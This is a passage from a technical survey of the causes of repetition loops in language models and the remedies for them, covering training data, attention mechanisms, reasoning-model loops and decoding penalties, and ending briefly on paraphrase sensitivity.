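| Both penalties | 0.058 | 0.013 |

These improvements are large, but a remedy can work without removing the cause. A penalty on repeated tokens would reduce repetition whether it came from the objective, the data or the network's design.

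Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, looked instead at when during training a model becomes prone to repetition. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages and tracked its predictions. Early on, it predicted a token that had already appeared in the text at about 90% of positions, whether a person or the model had written that text. It learned to predict new tokens only later. After 1,500 steps, its loss on unseen text began to rise, which is the usual signal to stop training, but it was still predicting far more repeated tokens than human text contains.

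So training can stop before a model has unlearned its early habit. Longer training brought the amount of repetition closer to the human level, but by then the model was memorising its 1,000 passages and its continuations no longer fitted their openings. The training set was kept small so that training could reach this late stage, and a model trained on billions of passages may behave differently.

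Guan and Huang's remedy uses the model's early tendency to repeat. They save a copy of the model early in training. Wherever that copy wrongly predicts a repeated token, they add its scores to those of the model still being trained, which must then offset the error to reach a low loss. Under greedy decoding, the share of tokens that had appeared among the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23% (human text has 17%), but long loops still occurred.

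### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace repetition to language itself. They start with a Markov model, in which each word depends only on the word before it. The table describes an invented three-word language. Each row gives the probabilities of the next word.

| Current word | rain | wind | and | End of text |
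|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| wind | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| and | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A word's inflow is the sum of its column. "And" has an inflow of 1.6 and "rain" has 0.5. Fu and colleagues argue that high-inflow words cause repetition because many paths lead back to them. After "rain and", the chance that the next two words are "rain and" again is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

We can now add the word "or", so that "rain" and "wind" each lead to "and" with a probability of 0.4 and to "or" with a probability of 0.4. Each connecting word leads to "rain" and "wind" equally often. The inflow of "and" halves to 0.8, and the chance of repeating "rain and" halves to 0.2, although texts are as likely to end as before.

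To sum over loops of every length, Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability:

$$\text{ARP}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^{k}}$$

*B* is the table without its last column, and *m* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the matrix's diagonal entries, each of which is a word's probability of returning to itself after 2*k* steps. For the three-word language, *m* is 4/3 and the sum is 3. Adding "or" raises *m* to 2 and lowers the sum to 1.33. Despite its name, the quantity can exceed 1, so it is better read as an index. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so *m* is 1 and the sum is infinite, because a loop such as "rain and rain and" never ends.

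Rebalanced encoding, the remedy that follows from this, merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, so that fewer tokens lead to "in". In a language modelling test, it reduced repetition to 0.156, compared with 0.191 for the better of two nucleus sampling settings. Human raters scored the texts almost the same for repetition, giving 3.40 to those produced with rebalanced encoding and 3.38 to the nucleus-sampled ones.

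In a Markov model, the probability of repeating a phrase does not depend on how often it has already appeared. In the three-word language, the chance of another "rain and" is 0.4 whether the phrase has occurred once or fifty times, and the chance of ten more in a row is about 0.0001. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real language models by assuming that those models deviate from a fixed table by amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates that assumption, because the deviations steadily raise the probability of repeated phrases. High inflow may help explain how a text returns to a phrase, but it cannot explain why a sampled text then keeps repeating it.

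### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves because their training data is repetitive. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court documents and medical papers, and sorted the passages in each by how repetitive they were. They divided each sorted collection into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and their output had more than ten times as much repetition as the data.

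Sorting by repetition may also sort by subject or style, so a second experiment used the full datasets. It tested repetition dropout, in which the training program finds phrases that occur more than once in a passage and, with a probability of 0.6, stops the model from attending to them. The model must then predict what comes next without them. As a control, Li and colleagues hid the same number of random tokens from the model.

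| Training on Wikipedia articles | rep-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 28.26 |

Human text had a rep-4 of 0.3%. Training with repetition dropout still used maximum likelihood, which counts against the idea that this objective makes loops unavoidable. But repetition dropout has a substantial drawback as a practical remedy. ScaleGrad reduced rep-4 to 4.4% with a perplexity of 24.72.

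The rise in perplexity shows that copying is useful. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half had a grammatical function. A quarter were related to the text's topic, and the rest were phrases like "pair of", for which English has few alternatives. Hiding earlier mentions made the topical words noticeably less probable but hardly affected the others. For example, an article about generals will mention generals again, and a model that could not use the first mention would predict the second badly.

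Guan and Huang also found that models loop more when the sentences in their training passages share more words. A model trained on ordinary Wikipedia passages got stuck in loops in 60% of its greedy continuations. The rate rose to 96% when each training passage consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, which turned out to share more words than ordinary text does. It fell to 2% when they chose unrelated sentences so that any five neighbours had at most one token in common.

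The data account also explains some of the effect attributed to inflow. Li and colleagues repeated Fu's merging of word pairs but merged only pairs that recurred within a passage. This affected 8.1% of the words, compared with 31.1% in Fu's version, and reduced repetition by about as much. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Instruction tuning helped when its examples contained little repetition. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, cut the rep-4 of Llama 2 7B from 38.5% to 8.9%, while training on instruction data built from Wikipedia left it at 36.8%. These results show how repetition depends on training data, but the models date from 2022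 and 2023, so the results don't measure how often current chatbots loop.

### How a network copies

An attention head is a component that passes information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads, known as induction heads, complete patterns by copying earlier text, a behavior the model can learn from its data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "the cat sat" and later "The cat". The head matches the second "cat" with the first, attends to the token that came after the first, and makes "sat" more likely. Once the model writes "sat", the text contains another copy of the phrase to match.

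The same heads support in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, so they are awkward to remove. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of letter sequences with and without a pattern, then asked it to classify a new one. The model has 1,024 heads, and switching off three or more of the strongest induction heads reduced the share of patterns it recognised by about 76 percentage points.

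Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop continued, much as the probabilities do in self-reinforcement.

Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings. Turning them up in texts that had no loop caused repetition. In a text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. But turning up random neurons also produced many loops, so some of the repetition may be a general effect of disturbing the model.

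The effect of switching off repetition neurons also depends on which layers they are in. Doan and colleagues found that switching off those in the last layers reduced pattern recognition by up to 60 percentage points, almost as much as removing induction heads. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition and only slightly impaired pattern recognition. Useful copying and repetitive looping therefore share some mechanisms, but not all.

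Not all loops work the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, produced the same repeated text from Pythia, a family of open models, in two ways. They first gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the openings of 16,000 human sentences and decoded greedily, and 82% of the continuations repeated themselves. For each repetitive continuation, they then built a second prompt that presented the repeated phrase twice.

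With the natural openings, the model gave the phrase a high probability from the first cycle, and many heads each contributed a little. With the prompts that contained copies, a few heads contributed most of the repetition, while others counteracted it. Two heads were active in both cases, but after natural openings their activity peaked only once the text contained two copies. A natural loop could therefore begin for some other reason, with the copying mechanism helping to continue it once there is text to copy.

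Some of the difference in confidence comes from the design. The team selected the natural openings because greedy decoding looped on them, so the phrase had to be the model's top choice from the start. The difference between the heads is harder to attribute to the design. Under nucleus sampling, when the prompt already contained several cycles, the copied phrases stayed almost the same even at high thresholds, while the natural loops varied more in what they repeated.

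The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output, leaving the other heads little influence. It also describes a separate finding that models represent repetition as a distinct feature.

### The same data in different models

If repetition came from data alone, models trained on the same text should behave alike. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compares 17 publicly available models. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds the model's most likely next token, drops the oldest token, and repeats. Some runs end up repeating a single token forever, such as a line break. The paper measures the fraction of 96 random starts that end this way.

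Several of the models had trained on the same collection, the Pile, and had similar sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Starts that end in a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 46% |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1% |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% |

RWKV and Mamba have different architectures from Pythia, but GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia, so that broad difference in architecture cannot explain the split. Models within each family also behaved similarly across sizes. The models differed more in whether they stayed at the line break than in whether they reached it. The largest GPT-Neo reached it from 59% of starts, more often than some Pythia models did, but rarely stayed there.

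The same data can therefore produce different behaviour on this test. Vera Zúñiga points out that this does not refute Li and colleagues, who changed the data and observed the effect. Comparing finished models cannot isolate a cause, because the families also differ in tokenizers, training schedules and much else. A version of Pythia trained on data with duplicate documents removed scored 43%, close to the original's 46%, but it went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

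The test also differs greatly from ordinary writing because the model sees only two tokens, and nobody has established how the result relates to rep-4 in generated text. When the window grew to 16 tokens, the effect disappeared in four of six models. The census is a reason to doubt that the data fully explains repetition, but it cannot show how much comes from the data and how much from the rest of the training recipe.

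The inflow account has less support. Runs ended on tokens with high inflow, but common tokens generally have high inflow. When Vera Zúñiga compared each of these tokens with the 50 closest to it in frequency, only one of 13 models had ended on a token with unusually high inflow.

### Changing two tokens

Changing the first few tokens of a loop can prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and located the point where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most likely candidates, then let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling.

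The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would have written the same loop again without the change, so the two tokens must have made the difference. With sampling, a second attempt might well have avoided the loop by luck, and Lee and colleagues do not report a comparison with trying again without the change. The method also cannot run during ordinary generation, because it can find where a loop began only after the loop has appeared.

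Their main concern was pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation to run. Removing parts of each layer and then retraining the model raised the rate of greedy loops from 26.6% to 63.1%. They suggest two reasons. The smaller network gives some probability to tokens that the original would have ruled out, which can start a loop. It also concentrates probability on one continuation where the original had several good ones, which leaves fewer ways to exit a loop.

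Each reason led to a training method. Both build on distillation, in which the pruned model, the student, learns to match the probabilities *q* of the original, the teacher. FOCUS multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

$$w=q^{\beta}+(1-q)^{\gamma}$$

This weight is 1 for tokens to which the teacher model assigns a probability of 0 or 1. With exponents above 1, the weight is lower for probabilities in between. It is meant to make the student match the teacher most closely near these extremes, and so to keep the student from assigning probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher.

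RePAIR works on the start of the loop. The pruned model writes a text that loops, and the program cuts it off just before the first repetition. The original model then writes a different continuation from there. The training loss is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;m+\ell^{+}-\ell^{-}\bigr)$$

where ℓ⁺ is the average loss per token on the good continuation and ℓ⁻ is the average on the looping one. Training stops pushing once the good continuation is ahead by the margin *m*. About 4,000 such pairs were enough.

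The table shows results for a pruned Llama 3.1 8B with nucleus sampling:

| Training after pruning | Looping texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| Distillation and unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.67 |
| Distillation and DITTO | 5.3% | 22.07 |
| Distillation and RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

A separate test repeated a sentence ten times and measured the chance that the model would continue the loop. FOCUS delayed the rise in that chance, and adding RePAIR lowered it further. But fewer loops did not always mean better writing. In comparisons judged by a language model, FOCUS and plain distillation each won 40.1% of the time, and the rest were ties.

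### Which explanations need exposure bias

Exposure bias is not necessarily the cause of loops, even though every loop involves a model continuing its own text. The inflow account works the same way whether a person or the model wrote the prefix. The data account does not need exposure bias either, since repetition dropout nearly eliminated repeated four-grams without training the model on its own output. Guan and Huang found too much repetition even after human-written prefixes.

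Self-reinforcement is a less clear case of exposure bias. Xu and colleagues put the repeated sentences in the prefix themselves, often using sentences that people had written, and the probability of another copy still rose. The effect therefore depends on the prefix containing copies, whether or not the model produced them. Yet teacher forcing almost never shows a model the same sentence five times in a row, so the model gets little training in how to leave a loop. Exposure bias describes this kind of gap, and DITTO fills it by training on artificially repeated text.

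Only one part of Welleck's argument, the build-up of errors, depends directly on exposure bias. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the harm from exposure bias did not grow with longer prefixes, but Arora and colleagues found that errors do accumulate. This explanation also fits greedy loops awkwardly, since they begin with the model's most likely tokens rather than an unlucky choice.

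The best evidence for exposure bias is how well training on a model's own text reduces repetition. Welleck's penalty reduced seq-rep-4 to 0.137 when applied to the model's own continuations, compared with 0.283 when applied to human text. But the two versions penalised different things, and the more successful one targeted the same four-grams that the measure counts. RePAIR also combines the model's own text with a direct penalty on loops. Separating the effect of the text from that of the penalty would require training a model on its own text with an objective that doesn't target repetition.

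## Loops in reasoning models and attempts to stop them during generation

Loops became rarer as models grew and instruction tuning improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Length is one reason. If a loop had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at each token, a 300-token reply would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, and a 30,000-token chain of thought would have a 26% chance. The training text probably matters too, because it contains chains of thought that restate facts, return to earlier steps and start again, and reasoning models learn to do the same.

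In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest in the United States. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-gram occurred at least 20 times. A looser rule that counted any 10-gram occurring ten times would have flagged 49% of the answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B instead of 4%, but nearly all the extra cases the team checked were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the model kept using.

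The table shows the share of looping answers at temperature 0 for two model families. All the models but QwQ-32B are students, trained on text that a teacher model wrote.

| Model | Teacher | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
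| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |

Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in what it learned, since a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. Results by problem difficulty also support this explanation. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest 20 problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest 20. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it, so easy problems gave them more chances to loop.

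The Phi-4 pair also allows a rough check on exposure bias. One version had a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model continues its own text during training. It looped on 45% of answers, compared with 43% for the version without reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning might have had a larger effect.

Another problem was to find the probability that a certain letter appears in the last of six two-letter words. OpenThinker3 1.5B got stuck restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The team cut off its answer just before the final loop, then had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The team also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with one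 of the student's. The teacher had not written the prefix, so unfamiliar text alone did not make it loop, at least on this problem.

### An easy step and a hard one

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher repeats a known fact with probability *p* and otherwise takes the next real step. The right step is one of *n* possibilities, depending on the problem, and each is right equally often. A student that cannot tell which problem calls for which step has to use the same probabilities every time. If it gives the easy step $q_0$ and the hard steps $q_1$ to $q_n$, its average loss is

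$$L=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the average frequencies in the training text:

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With *p* at 0.3 and *n* at 5, the student assigns a probability of 0.3 to the easy step and 0.14 to each hard step. The teacher takes the right step 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress, while greedy decoding from the student's would always repeat the fact. The easy step is the student's most likely choice whenever *n* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 2.33 here, so three indistinguishable options are enough.

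The student's probability for the easy step is exactly right, and all its training prefixes came from the teacher, so the loop can arise without a build-up of errors. Sampling makes repetition less likely, but this effect weakens as the temperature falls. The student would repeat the fact 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers, with about 85 million parameters, to find their way through a graph. A start node leads to a hub, and five separate paths lead from the hub, one of them to the goal. Choosing the right path at the hub is the hard step, because everywhere else only one edge leads forward. The training text consisted of walks that moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.3.

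With greedy decoding, the model tended to go back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice of path. Higher temperatures ended most loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never included a wrong path, so the model had learned to take the same path after every restart. When the training walks included some wrong turns, accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose to 72.25%, but the walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. On a graph with shorter paths, the model learned which path to take at the hub, and looping almost disappeared.

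These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. In the original graph experiments, a bug included padding tokens in training. Retraining the models changed some details but not the main conclusions.

### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop while working through real reasoning steps. When asked to count certain multiples of 22, OpenThinker3 1.5B made an error that led to a contradiction, then started over and repeated the same error and contradiction several times.

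A second graph experiment reproduced this pattern without any hard step. Each training walk took one of five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2, and the trained model was off by up to about 0.05. The same path had the highest probability on consecutive visits to the start 80% of the time. Errors of this size would hardly matter if they changed from visit to visit. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most-visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of walks. At the higher temperatures tested, it found the goal in about 99% of walks, and at a temperature of 1 its walks were no longer than the teacher's.

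Self-reinforcement could explain why the model still ranks a path first after taking it. But the second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never picks, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so the preference partly comes from what the model learned about the graph. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited paths eliminated the repeated visits under greedy decoding.

Self-reinforcement itself may need very little repetitive training text. In the first graph task, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant during a loop. When one training example in 1,000 was a walk that did nothing but loop, the probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued. An ideal predictor would behave similarly. An ordinary walk makes the round trip from start to hub and back with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always makes it. After five round trips, the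 odds that the walk is one of the looping ones are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{1}{0.21^5}\approx 2.45$$

or a probability of about 71%. The rarity of repeated sentences in human text is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models learn to loop by imitation.

### What happens before a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark that provokes loops with 700 problems of seven kinds. Three kinds require long calculations, such as square roots to many digits, and four require careful tracking of steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. A model can get stuck in a numerical loop, repeating a cycle of digits, or in a statement loop, repeating sentences.

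Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, in up to 45% of answers, while none of the eight base and instruction-tuned models produced them in more than 3%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, looped on about 5% of the problems when they used extended reasoning, and these loops were almost always numerical.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop removes much of the conflict:

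| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Larger models in both families had fewer statement loops, but numerical loops became more common with size in Qwen3.

Statement loops usually began when a model could not solve a problem and kept trying. Sentences opening with words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and the model attended more to earlier uses of those words. This correlation comes from 50 looping and 50 normal answers, and the words may only be signs that the model is stuck. Numerical loops tended to start when a long calculation filled the context with digits.

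In a statement loop, the content also starts repeating before the wording does. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups based on the network's internal activity for each one. The text was already cycling through the same few groups before any sentence recurred word for word. Their early-warning method looks for the shift in activity that comes with a surge of second-guessing in the text. It keeps a running total of deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. They report that it predicts statement loops in several models. It does not apply to numerical loops, and it does not specify what the model should do after an alarm.

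### Temperature and locked loops

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. In Pipis and colleagues' tests this largely worked, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. A higher temperature makes a model more likely to try something other than the easy step, but does not help the model recognise the right one. Some numerical loops on LoopBench also persisted at a temperature of 1.

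Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can leave a loop at all. If $Q_j$ is the chance of completing copy *j* of the repeated phrase, the chance that a loop with *k* copies lasts for *m* more is

$$Q_k\times Q_{k+1}\times\dots\times Q_{k+m-1}$$

Plain sampling keeps every factor below 1, so the model can always leave the loop, but it may hardly ever do so. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy was about 10% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.016% for Qwen3 8B. At those rates, the Llama model would almost certainly leave within another 100 copies, while the Qwen model would have a 98% chance of still looping after that many.

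Under nucleus sampling, a loop is locked when the probability of each token in the repeated phrase reaches the threshold by itself, so that no other token can be sampled. Chen and Wang fed repeated phrases to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the phrases were locked by the end of the test, depending on the model. Lower temperatures make locking easier if the software applies them before the threshold. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with an original probability of 0.823 reaches the 0.9 threshold.

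Removing the threshold prevents locks but not long loops. Chen and Wang asked for 360 structured outputs, such as tables, lists and JSON. With its recommended settings, Llama 3.1 8B looped until it hit the length limit in 54 of them. At a temperature of 0.6 with no threshold, it still did so in 40. At a temperature of 1 it never looped to the limit, but it produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% under the recommended settings.

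### Penalties for repeated tokens

A repetition penalty lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by a constant and multiplying negative scores by it. Its effect depends on the scores' actual values, whereas the original probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a token that has appeared has a score of 20 and an unused token has 17, which makes the first about 20 times as likely. A penalty of 1.3 cuts the 20 to 15.4, making the unused token about five times as likely as the repeated one. If the scores had been 0 and −3, the original probabilities would have been the same, but the penalty would have changed nothing.

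Correct text also needs repeated tokens, so a repetition penalty can damage it. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced some loops in Google's Gemma 4 models. At 1.30, however, the E4B model could no longer write working code in the programming language Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts at one task, it ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. After using the command `writeln!`, it wrote `writable!`, which does not exist. It also began to refuse requests with "I cannot help with thus". The code was unaffected at 1.15, and the larger 31B model still wrote valid code at 1.30, so a safe value for one model may be harmful for another.

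A frequency penalty grows each time the model uses a token, so in long texts it can effectively ban frequently used tokens. At a setting of 0.3, a token used 500 times loses 150 points from its score. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found that this setting made QwQ-32B repeat one token until the penalty became too large, then switch to repeating another.

Chen and Wang's analysis explains why the size of a penalty matters. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, a looping token becomes the only one that can be sampled once its probability reaches 0.9. Subtracting 2 from its score raises that limit to at most about 0.985 if the penalty leaves the other tokens alone, and in many loops the token's probability rises higher still. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually allow another token to be sampled, provided that enough probability remains on tokens it has not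 penalised. Counting a token's uses only within the last 64 tokens removes this guarantee, because the penalty then stops growing.

### Penalties for repeated phrases

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token for extending a phrase that has already appeared. If the last *M* tokens match an earlier passage, DRY subtracts

$$0.8\times1.75^{M-2}$$

from the score of the token that followed that passage. The penalty is 0.8 for a two-token match, 7.5 for six tokens and 70 for ten. To protect formatting, matches cannot cross a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. A JSON record contains one of these every few tokens, so the match keeps starting again from zero and the penalty never gets large.

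Chen and Wang confirmed this weakness by inserting colons into repeated sentences. Of the loops that were locked under nucleus sampling, 61% stayed locked under DRY when the colons were six tokens apart, but only 0.2% did when they were eight apart. In ordinary generation with six models, all 199 loops under DRY had at most seven tokens between these marks.

Their remedy counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring the formatting marks, and triples the penalty each time this recurs. They tested this count both alongside DRY and in place of it. The loop figures below cover 1,800 structured outputs from five models, and the last two columns are for Qwen3 4B alone.

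| Decoding | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Successful copying tasks, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 126 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 29 |
| DRY and count | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| Count only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 76 |

DRY's most serious drawback is that it lowers accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Derivations constantly reuse expressions, which DRY penalises. In one case the model correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave its final answer as (a+5)(a+2). DRY's developers had found almost no loss with Llama 3 70B on easier problems, so the damage may depend on the model and the task. The count avoids this loss because it acts only on longer and more frequent repetition. However, it still interferes when a user wants text copied, and four of the five models produced fewer of the requested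 items with it than with DRY.

The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty borrows from file compression, in which repeated text is cheap to store because the program can point to an earlier copy. Ginart and colleagues compare the latest 32 tokens with the 512 before them. For each possible next token, they estimate the change in storage cost, in bits:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\log_2 |V| & \text{if the token is not in the window}\\ \log_2\delta & \text{if it last appeared }\delta\text{ tokens back}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{d-l-1}{ld}\right)-1 & \text{if it extends a match}\end{cases}$$

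Here |*V*| is the vocabulary size, *l* is the length of the match and *d* is its distance. The method adds 0.15 × Δ to each token's score. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a new token gains about 2.5 points, a token last seen 64 tokens ago gains 0.9, and one that extends a long match loses about 0.15.

The LZ penalty almost eliminated loops in QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, even with greedy decoding, and did not reduce their scores on AIME or on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It slowed generation by at most 0.55%. The best repetition penalty still left up to about 4% of answers looping at low temperatures. But the LZ penalty gives a new token an advantage of at most about 2.7 points over a looping one. By Chen and Wang's formula, with the threshold of 0.95 used in these tests, a looping token with a probability above roughly 0.996 would still lock. The penalty probably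 works by acting early, before a loop becomes that certain. Ginart and colleagues also expect it to interfere with requests such as repeating a letter 100 times.

### Changing the network's memory or its neurons

Penalties alter the network's output scores. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what the network can attend to. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache. LoopGuard watches for low variety and high compressibility in the text, and for a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated ending from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text.

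Xu, Wu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. (Their benchmark is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to Duan's.) With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped. LoopGuard reduced this to 1.3% to 2.7%, and question answering on a separate test did not get worse. However, two of LoopGuard's warning signs, with the same thresholds, are also part of the test's definition of a loop, so the reduction is less conclusive than it looks. Repetition in different words can escape both.

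Lazaridis and colleagues changed the network's weights instead. They asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations. The smallest model, E2B, often got about halfway and then kept repeating one name. In one answer, 41 of the 88 entries were Volans. Reversing the output of a single neuron removed all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 answers to other prompts, the edit only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, because it removed five loops but introduced three new ones. The model also finished fewer answers, 81 instead of 90.

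Editing more neurons worked better on the new prompts. Switching off three neurons in E4B reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 answers, and switching off 1,062 in the 31B model reduced them from 13 to 3. All the loops in these tests came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so the edits may not help with other tasks. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer answers, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the same text exactly. One kept returning to the title of a television episode for thousands of tokens, apparently because it had not learned the title.

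Stopping the repetition did not always make the model finish its answer. In a test on Qwen3.5 4B, editing 100 neurons removed the loop from 111 of 181 looping answers, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the length limit. Training the model with FTPO, the method from the Antislop study, removed all 181 loops, but 113 of those answers still hit the limit.

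## Different answers to inputs that mean the same

A model is oversensitive if its output changes too much when its input is reworded. The opposite problem is overstability, in which the output doesn't change when the meaning of the input does.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish" as paraphrases. Deleting "not" from either sentence reverses its meaning, though it changes fewer words than the paraphrase does. The amount of changed text is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer should change. Testing for oversensitivity alone also makes little sense, because a model that answered "yes" to every question would pass.

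*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested overstability, although researchers sometimes cite its experiment as evidence of oversensitivity. The experiment used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added a distracting sentence to each paragraph. For example, a paragraph might explain that Anna Berg designed the town library, and the added sentence might say that Paul Lind designed the town museum. If a system then names Lind as the library's designer, it has treated a sentence about the museum as if it were about the library, because the two sentences share most of their words. This looks like oversensitivity because the system's answer has changed although the correct one has not. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), even the most robust published system fell from 79.6% to 46.6% on F1,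 a measure of how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

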